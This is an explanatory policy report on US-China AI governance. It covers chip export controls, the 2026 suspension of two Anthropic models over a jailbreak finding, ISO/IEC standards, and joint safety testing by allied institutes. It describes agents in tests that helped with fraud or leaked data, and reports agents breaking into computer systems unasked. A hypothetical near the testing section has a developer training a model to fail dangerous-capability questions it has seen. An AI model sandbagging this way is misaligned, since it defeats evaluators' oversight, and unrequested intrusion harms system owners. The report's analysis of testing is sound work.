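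That is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre in Norway with 2,000 such chips could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without triggering this requirement, but not 800. Dividing the chips between linked sites makes no difference. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to customers, as online shops and social networks do.

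The rule can apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. The US also extended its licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and added one for the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

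The same rule ended a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the government never enforced it. American policy thus became stricter about the hardware that runs AI while dropping its general control on the models.

The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies its regulations didn't cover selling computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it that authority. In its announcement, BIS stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

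### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's statement, the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

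The government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found, according to MLex (2026). Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It had seen the technique used to identify a few simple flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if officials treated every narrow jailbreak this way.

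Washington eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after negotiations. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed in the models. OpenAI, which had agreed to limit GPT-5.6, said such oversight should not become permanent.

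The order targeted foreigners, but it led an American company, Anthropic, to make safety promises. Washington controlled the permission Anthropic badly needed to serve its customers, and could see whether the company complied. It has no comparable leverage over a Chinese developer that has already published its model.

### Do American rules travel with American products?

Supporters of exports argue that countries that depend on American technology will come to follow American rules. When BIS announced the November restrictions, it promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate business. The best evidence that this works comes from third countries. A data centre that wants restricted chips must be able to tell its suppliers which customers have Chinese owners. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their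 chip imports and power use.

Those rules spread because the suppliers could withhold chips, but the rules concern who uses the computing power. The conditions the law firms describe don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Officials decide each licence individually, so they could ask a Chinese customer for such tests in return for a licence, but the small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing would rather do without the chips than depend on Washington.

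Wong and Fedasiuk make the same claim about Chinese exports. They count more than $22 billion of Chinese investment and contracts in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. They suggest that a government that buys cheap Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations for convenience. This is plausible for countries with few regulators. But the investment figures only show where China has an opportunity to influence regulation, not whether it has done so. A better test would be to compare the later laws of countries that bought Chinese systems with those of similar countries that didn't.

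The argument that dependence on a rival's AI encourages a country to adopt the rival's rules fails in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy because of their price, performance and ease of customisation. It recommended building an American alternative, identifying which models were in use, and deterring the extraction of American models' abilities. The chairmen compared the models' spread to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Washington later paid to remove. Dependence on Chinese technology had made these politicians more suspicious and no more inclined to adopt China's rules.

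### Does denial leave room for care?

The case for withholding access depends on the leader's margin over its rivals, which in some race models determines how careful the leader can be without being overtaken. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, to gain "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". This works only if the controls on access slow China down and American developers use some of the extra time for safety.

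The first half has some support. Bessent's remarks suggest that Chinese chipmakers remained far behind, and CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind American ones. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. American companies also had more money and an early start, and Chinese developers could partly make up for missing chips through distillation and rented computing. RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers may eventually discover withheld technical insights themselves, but argues that even a few months' delay could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up sharply.

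There is less evidence that American companies use the lead for safety. The June suspension accidentally tested whether the lead could survive a pause, because it kept Anthropic's strongest public model off the market for almost three weeks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported critics' complaint that this gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, but that model was still months behind the best American ones. The lead was evidently large enough to survive a three-week interruption. However, Anthropic did not choose the interruption, so it is little evidence of what a company would do voluntarily.

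Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety fed by China's other strengths, many of which matter little to frontier AI. If she is right, a longer lead would not bring more caution, because politicians would keep demanding that America get further ahead first. Bessent used the lead in much this way when he called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, any time American laboratories spend on caution weakens the defence.

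The argument also omits the effect on the country that is behind. Denying chips to Chinese developers may slow them down, but it gives them no reason to be more careful. It could even encourage them to use more of their limited computing power for training and less for testing.

### Does Beijing see safety as a trap?

Critics of withholding access fear that it convinces Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Some Chinese writers do see it that way. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translated an American think-tank report that urged the American government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, looking for jailbreaks and hijacking, and to coordinate the response with allies. In the preface, the Chinese editors wrote that these "security threats" were ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China. They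 also recalled how American companies had limited Russia's use of software after the invasion of Ukraine, which helps explain why foreign customers might want a model that nobody can switch off.

One magazine's preface is weak evidence of the government's views, but official positions are similar. China's safety framework treats foreign export controls as a risk, and Chinese officials complained about them at the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The June order may have added to the suspicion, since Washington dealt with a safety problem using the same legal tool it uses to contain China.

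Chinese conduct in late 2026 fits the argument less well. While Washington was tightening its controls, Chinese companies reduced their models' cyberattack abilities and Beijing proposed its own export restrictions. In early November a planning official described a broad consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, and said China would build security into development. No Chinese regulator or developer is known to have dropped a precaution because of American chip policy. Officials who had concluded that AI safety was merely an American trick would have had little reason to ask their own companies for more of it.

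Suspicion probably does more harm to agreements than to domestic precautions. China can protect its own networks without trusting Washington, but to accept an American test or a shared limit, it has to trust that the results won't be used to justify another ban. The damage to agreements still has limits. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that in the week of 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new controls. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of closer cooperation on AI.

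## What can standards bodies contribute?

American and Chinese specialists already write AI standards together. They do so in JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018 under an American chair. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 countries as participating members, 26 as observers, and more than 800 experts.

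The committee's standards are voluntary, but they can still affect what companies do, because governments and customers often make an agreed standard a condition of doing business.

### How a standard is made

Each country has one member and one vote. A private organisation, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), represents the United States, and a government agency represents China. The ISO/IEC directives for 2026 lay down these stages:

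| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A country's member, or another body with the right to propose, suggests a standard; members usually have 12 weeks to vote | Support from two-thirds of participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
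| Enquiry | All national members can vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text over six weeks | The same majorities |

Consensus means general agreement, with no important group among those concerned sustaining its opposition on a matter of substance. It doesn't require unanimity, and objectors have no veto, though they can appeal. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection is serious enough to count.

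Neither Washington nor Beijing can block a standard on its own in the later votes. If all 49 participating members voted at the enquiry stage and nobody else did, it would take 13 votes against to block the text. Countries that took no part in the drafting can also vote, according to ISO.

With the usual periods for voting and comment, these stages take at least 38 weeks, and writing the text takes much longer. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless they grant an extension of up to a year. Even small changes can be slow. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) moved an amendment to its standard on AI terminology to a 36-month schedule, with publication due in October 2026. A committee that wants to publish sooner can issue a technical specification instead, which needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting but no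 worldwide enquiry.

### American and Chinese roles

The committee's American chair, Wael William Diab, judges whether the members have reached consensus. He will serve until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. A Chinese expert, Ning Sun, leads the working group on computational methods.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) that more than 100 Chinese experts take part, about one in eight of the total. They have led six published documents and are leading five more. SESEC also credits China with leading the working group on data, but the committee's own plan names an American as its leader.

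Most of the Chinese-led documents cover technical subjects such as data quality and computing hardware, but two are closer to the dangers that worry both governments. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers keeping automated AI systems under control, and TS 25568, still a draft in December 2025, gives guidance on the risks of generative AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It must then choose safeguards, explain why it left out any that the standard lists, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

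The standard took about four years to write. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. ChatGPT was released two years after that approval, and the standard was published in December 2023.

Certification companies, not ISO, issue the certificates. An organisation hires one of these companies, whose auditors read its documents, interview staff and check samples of its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. National accreditation bodies check the certification companies. These companies issued the first certificates before July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, special rules for auditors of AI management.

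Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in late 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, also have one, and China adopted the standard unchanged as a national standard in 2024. On paper, developers in both countries therefore follow the same management procedure, and outsiders have checked that they do.

But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice far more help with a pathogen than the internet does. The standard requires the developer to assess that risk, record it and decide how to treat it. But the developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk, and the standard contains no test score above which it must withhold the model. Anthropic's 2026 decision to weaken its promise to pause development therefore did not obviously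 conflict with its certificate. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products.

### What gives a voluntary standard force

Countries can adopt an international standard as a national one, either word for word or with changes. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, but its experts plan substantial changes to the international draft guidance on generative AI. SESEC reports that Alibaba Cloud staff helped write that draft and borrowed its structure for a Chinese standard, though they expected few of its technical details to suit China. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first to gain an early advantage. Safety texts are spreading both into and out of China, but countries may end up with standards that share chapter headings and have different requirements.

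Buyers can also make a standard compulsory for their suppliers. A hospital or ministry, for example, could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before signing a contract.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that this presumption applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has not been cited there, so following it does not give a company this presumption. A company that follows one cybersecurity standard for international markets and another for the EU must work out for itself how the two correspond.

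International standards work can still affect European law indirectly. The European committee and SC 42 plan to vote jointly on a series of specifications for AI in safety-related equipment, and the EU could later cite a European version. If it did, American and Chinese experts would have helped write a rule that exporters in both countries had reason to follow.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also favour international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation follows the international standard, other members must presume that it doesn't obstruct trade unnecessarily. In 2002, Peru used the agreement against an EU rule that let only one species of fish be called "sardines". The EU lost because an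 international food standard also allowed the name for Peru's species.

A government that invented its own safety test for imported AI equipment might have to defend it in the same way. But the agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier models as an online service. National security also counts as a legitimate aim, and both the United States and China would probably invoke it. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the ruling unresolved.

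### A contest for markets

These legal effects give states a reason to compete over what a standard contains. A new rule favours companies that already meet it, as California's limits on car exhaust did. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China is trying to gain this advantage in AI. They cite a 2025 Chinese government report of 505 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC, and attempts to lead 285 international technical standards. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and has worked on translating its own standards as a reference for Southeast Asia.

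Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries copied Chinese rules on training data, registration and labelling, an American developer would have to pay for a separate version of its model, leave the market, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes. They compare this to Google's position in China, where it censored its search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010. They criticise the Trump administration for treating international standards bodies as a hindrance instead of competing in them.

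The number of proposals is weak evidence of influence over AI. SC 42 had published only 40 documents by September 2025 and had 61 projects under way, so most of the 505 proposals must have concerned other subjects. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about whether China is simply maximising volume. A Chinese proposal also needs votes and experts from other countries. The censorship rules that Wong and Fedasiuk describe are national standards, and China may find it easier to spread them through agreements with individual governments, because a committee of 49 countries would not have to approve them.

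Rivals also have a reason to agree, because they need common measures to trade. A buyer comparing a Chinese image-recognition system with an American one needs both sellers to calculate accuracy in the same way. Chinese experts led the work on an international specification for this in 2022, and American companies lose nothing by using it. Exporters from both countries would also rather pass one test that Japan, Brazil and Germany all accept than a different test for each.

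*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records the decisions of the standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 as unanimous unless otherwise noted. They include support for a joint group on certification schemes for AI systems, but setting up a group requires little of a rival state. American and Chinese experts met again in Singapore in April 2026, according to Indiplomacy (2026).

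The two countries may have less need for common measures if they buy less from each other. At the Chinese committee's meeting in December 2025, a senior official, Yang Lei, described a move from an "open-loop" AI industry that relied on foreign technology to a "closed-loop" one, in which China would supply its own chips and models and its own methods of testing them.

### The precedent of encryption

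Governments have faced a similar choice over encryption, which protects banks and shops but also hides spies' messages. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new cipher. It published 15 candidates and let anyone try to break them. In 2000 it chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). American agencies had to use approved encryption for sensitive data, so suppliers built AES into their products. ISO and IEC later included it in an international standard, and people across the world, including in China, now rely on it.

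It mattered that the contest was open because a standard can contain a hidden weakness. In the mid-2000s, NIST, ISO and IEC all adopted a method of generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output and so read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had created this weakness on purpose, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. When the NSA offered ISO two new ciphers, experts from allied countries were among those who objected, and ISO's security committee dropped the ciphers in 2018.

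China tried to use an encryption standard to favour its own companies. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in China must use a Chinese security method, whose details only selected Chinese companies had. After American protests it postponed the rule in 2004, and in 2006 ISO members rejected the method in favour of an American-backed one that used AES. China had more success when it published its ciphers for others to examine. ISO and IEC added one of them, SM4, to the same international standard as AES in 2021. That standard lists several ciphers, so two countries can comply with it while using different ones.

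A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. A standard for AI safety tests could likewise publish the method and keep the questions secret, as Britain's Inspect software already allows. Publishing the method would let Chinese experts look for American bias in it, and American experts look for Chinese bias.

Companies have a weaker commercial incentive to adopt AI safety standards than encryption standards. Two computers can't exchange encrypted messages unless they use the same cipher, so a company that refuses the standard can't exchange them with anyone who uses it. An AI model works just as well if its developer never tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. A cipher also protects a company as soon as the company uses it, while a safety test may delay its product.

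### Standards for testing frontier models

SC 42 began to supply the missing testing methods in 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), technical specification 42119-2, gives an overview of how to test AI systems, putting more effort where the risks are greater. Other parts of the series cover red-teaming and how to check that a system meets its requirements.

In April, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced ISO/IEC 42119-8, the part closest to frontier models. This proposed standard covers benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, is helping to write it and describes what makes a benchmark useful as one of its main questions. That question matters between rivals because the choice of benchmarks can change how far behind a model looks, as with DeepSeek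 V4 Pro.

Both countries are also writing their own texts. China published a three-part national standard for large models in 2025, including methods for testing them. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped with the first two parts. NIST began preparing early drafts on AI testing that standards bodies could start from, hoping to save time.

Time is the main obstacle. A standard that entered the process in April 2026 and took the full 36 months would not appear until 2029. SC 42's plan places a possible topic related to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) at least five years away. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument that AI safety institutes have more expertise than ISO and IEC and so could write standards faster, though others might consider the institutes less legitimate. The institutes could develop a test first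 and pass it to SC 42 once it had proved useful.

A standard that is slow to develop can still be valuable if it covers things that change little between models. Testers could agree on how to record which safeguards were switched off, how many attempts a model had and how much computing power it used. Chinese and American laboratories could then read each other's results without first arguing about what the numbers meant. Each would still have to decide for itself which results were bad enough to stop a release.

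## Can rivals test AI models together without helping each other build them?

Rivals give up little by recording test results in the same way, since each can still run its own tests in private. Joint testing is harder because two teams that test a model together must exchange methods, questions or access to the model, and any of these could help the other side build a more dangerous system.

A developer with a good test for cyberattack skills can run it after each change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score. RAND notes that such a test could also help train those skills into a model. If software can mark the answers, for example, the developer can reward the model for correct ones during training.

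Testers also try to find out the most a model can do, because a criminal might later do the same. Their techniques, called elicitation, are just as useful to a developer who wants a stronger product. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now a standing instruction for some reasoning models.

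Test questions can be dangerous. A specialist who writes a test on growing a pathogen has to work out which steps are difficult, and the marking guide describes how to do them correctly. Results are sensitive too. A rival can learn from a low score where a model is weak, and attackers could use a record of failed safeguards to get past them.

### Three exercises among allies

Most of the evidence on joint testing by governments comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the network had published three joint exercises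 by October 2026.

| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages; cyberattack skills | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight |
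| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Whether AI agents leak private information or help with fraud, in nine languages; cyberattack skills | Open and closed models, all unnamed |

In the first exercise, three teams got different scores from the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that each team gave Llama eight worked examples and then school mathematics problems. The American team scored 96.4 per cent, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9. When the teams compared their code and the model's written answers, they found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways and allowed different lengths of working. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

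Suppose the test had measured something dangerous, and the three countries had agreed to hold back any model that scored above 93. On the original scores, the United States and Britain would have held back Llama, and Singapore would have released it.

The teams also got different scores for reading comprehension, with the American team reporting 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. This time the difference came from the teams' methods rather than a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, so their score was closer to the best the model could do. The British score was closer to what a casual user would get. A government worried about skilled attackers would want a score measured the American way.

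For the second exercise, the members agreed in advance on the instructions for the cyber tests and used Britain's Inspect software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time when they compared results. Marking answers in ten languages was harder. A language model graded the answers and human reviewers checked the grades. Adan and colleagues report that the reviewers disagreed with the model more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the languages, including 18.9 per cent of the time in Japanese.

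France also gave its partners an internal cyber benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which Britain ran ten times. So allies have shared sensitive test questions as well as methods.

The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the testers took most of their roughly 160 fraud and privacy tasks from public benchmarks. They reworded questions as instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent tried to send it to a criminal.

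The agents often behaved unsafely. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one model's best pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent and the other's was about 35 per cent. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the highest rates were about 99 per cent, though the two exercises differed too much for a close comparison. The models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers on about a quarter of the tasks.

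The cyber testers found that bugs in the simulated computers could make a dangerous model look safe. The models had run into these bugs on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. More capable models would probably have found a way around the bugs, but the scores may still have been too low. Doubling the amount of text each model could produce, by contrast, made almost no difference to its success.

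### What the exercises can show about rivals

The network's members are mostly American allies, and China isn't one of them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members without China, and Adan and colleagues still counted the same ten in November. According to *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026), Kenya has joined both this network and the new AI organisation that China founded in July. Kenya could carry ideas between the two groups, but there is no evidence that it has.

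The exercises show that skilled testers can align their methods. They are weak evidence that rivals would try to do so, because the members revealed little of importance. None of the three exercises covered biological weapons, and most of the named benchmarks were public. The members wanted to improve their methods and did not use the results to decide whether any model was safe to release. Even the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

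The mathematics test also shows that rivals would find it hardest to work out why their results differ. The three teams met every week and traced their disagreement by sharing code and the model's answers. If American and Chinese laboratories got different scores on a biological test, they would need to share the same kinds of records to find out why, including the model's answers to dangerous questions.

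Rivals would also have to decide who runs the tests. Adan and colleagues examined each member's part in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published reports don't show Canada running a model in any of the exercises. The reports may not fully cover the smaller partners' work, but they suggest that an institute can contribute a good deal to a test without being able to repeat it. Allies can accept this arrangement, but China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust a result that only the other could produce.

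Rivals could both run the same test on the same open-weight model. Neither side would reveal a secret model, since both could already download the one they were testing. Japan and Australia did something like this in the second exercise, when they repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results. The approach resembles the American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

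A joint test of unreleased models would give China more new access than it would give the United States. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 without a Chinese partner because Moonshot had published the model's parameters, but Chinese officials can't download the leading American models. The United States would gain only a look at a Chinese model a few weeks before its developer published it. This difference would shrink if more Chinese developers kept their best models closed.

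### Which subjects carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to distinguish safe cooperation from unsafe. They rate four areas of technical work against four risks: joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

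| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written procedures) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
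| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the more suitable areas, though they don't tell rivals to avoid the other two. Verification means confirming what a developer or state has already claimed, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, whereas a test can uncover abilities nobody knew about. The two sides can also agree in advance to limit what a verifier can see. Bucknall and colleagues compare these limits to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

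Verification still has dangers. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice how its owners guard it. A rival that helps design the checking equipment might hide a flaw in it that lets the rival fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Examples include safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and general standards for protecting a model's parameters. But work that reveals no secrets may also teach little. The paper assesses risks without weighing the benefits, and its ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The researchers recognise that a single rating covers very different activities. They think joint tests for false or biased content would carry little danger, while tests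 of cyberattack skills might expose secrets.

RAND draws the boundary elsewhere, preferring non-technical subjects such as risk management, the "red lines" at which a capability becomes alarming, and how to run a safety institute. These subjects overlap with the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour, but RAND's approach would leave out most work on verification. RAND also accepts that non-technical help could make China confident enough to use AI in riskier ways.

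The risk of cooperating probably depends more on whether rivals share common knowledge or secrets than on how technical the work is. The network's mathematics test was highly technical but revealed nothing useful to a weapon maker. A written red line can reveal more if it describes exactly which biological skill a government fears.

Scientists already cooperate on published work. Bucknall and colleagues cite evidence that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. China and the United States also contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a 2024 review of existing research.

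Such work shows that the two countries' scientists can agree on methods and evidence, at least when anyone can read the results, but not that they could share secret tests. Joint research can also advance AI everywhere, which is the first of the four risks. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that let developers everywhere build much better AI.

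### One biological test at three levels of detail

If American and Chinese officials wanted to compare how they test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they could share their tests' aims, procedures, or questions.

At the first level, each side tells the other which danger it tests for, when it tests, and what happens after a bad result. A government might explain that its developers must test before release whether a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and must restrict any model that could. This reveals almost nothing new, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Shanghai AI Lab have already published similar statements. The gain is political, because each government would have a specific promise from the other and could object if a developer released a powerful model without the test.

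But neither side could tell whether the other's test was any good. A laboratory could keep its promise to test a model by asking it ten easy questions and declaring it safe.

At the second level, the two sides also explain their test procedures, including who took part, how long they had, how the testers marked the answers and whether the model's safeguards were switched off. These details can change the result. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who had the model scored about two and a half times as much as people with only the internet. Suppose a Chinese laboratory repeated the trial with trained biologists, who scored 50 per cent without the model and 70 per cent with it. The model would seem to raise scores to only 1.4 times the original level, largely because the participants already knew more.

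At this level, each side mainly gives away its elicitation techniques. An American laboratory that explained how it got the best biological answers from its model would help a Chinese laboratory do the same. The two sides could leave those techniques out and still exchange the rest. Some of this knowledge is already public, because the network's 2026 guidance for outside testers covers elicitation as well as choosing benchmarks and keeping records.

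At the third level, they exchange the questions and marking guides. Both sides could then run the same test and check each other's scores. But they would also hand over expert knowledge of how to make a weapon, and every extra copy might leak to a third party. According to UK AISI, an article by Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding biological and cyber questions and new ways around safeguards.

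Sharing the questions can also ruin the test. Developers usually train for high scores, but they benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Say a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its developer has seen 40 of the questions in advance, including 20 the model can answer. The developer could train the model to get those 20 wrong, cutting its score to 30 without making it less useful to someone who asked about anything else.

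| What they exchange | What each side gains | What each side gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | A promise that it can hold the other to | Almost nothing |
| The procedure | Results that it can interpret | Elicitation techniques, unless it leaves them out |
| The questions | A direct check on the other's scores | Weapons knowledge and the secrecy that keeps the test honest |

Technology might eventually let rivals test a model without sharing the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In principle, one side could supply secret questions and the other a secret model, and both would see only the final score. But each side would have to trust the equipment, and a government that fears a hidden switch in foreign hardware would want to inspect the equipment first.

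A simpler approach would combine the second level with a harmless exercise. The two sides could first run a public mathematics or chemistry test on the same open-weight model and compare records until their scores matched. Each would then use the same software on its own secret biological questions. This would remove mistakes like the one that lowered Singapore's score, though neither side could check the other's final result.

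### What Bessent offered in November 2026

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in New York that Washington and Beijing expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remark, which came nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent did not mention joint tests, shared questions or access to unreleased models.

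"Best practices" would most naturally cover the aim of a test and the less sensitive parts of the procedure. At a minimum, American officials could share the network's guidance and NIST's, both of which are already public. A more useful exchange would cover how each side chooses its limits, who can delay a release and how testers record a model's failures. This would involve little tacit knowledge, so it might need less trust than Russian and American warhead designers had to build.

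The two governments may also find it easier to begin with less frightening subjects. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building a test for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. The network covered both subjects in its exercises, and neither side would reveal much about weapons by exchanging information on them. But agreement on data leaks would not show either government whether developers in the other country had tested their newest models for help with a pathogen.

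## What brought Washington and Beijing to talk about AI incidents?

Bessent's promise to exchange testing methods built on a September 2026 agreement between the two governments to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their first official talks on AI, in 2024, had gone badly. Between those talks and the agreement, American developers built models that alarmed officials in both capitals, and AI agents broke into computer systems without being asked to.

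### A failed start in Geneva

The idea of an emergency line for AI predates the models that made it seem urgent. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting one when Xi met President Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. When officials followed up in Geneva in May 2024, four attendees told the newspaper, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

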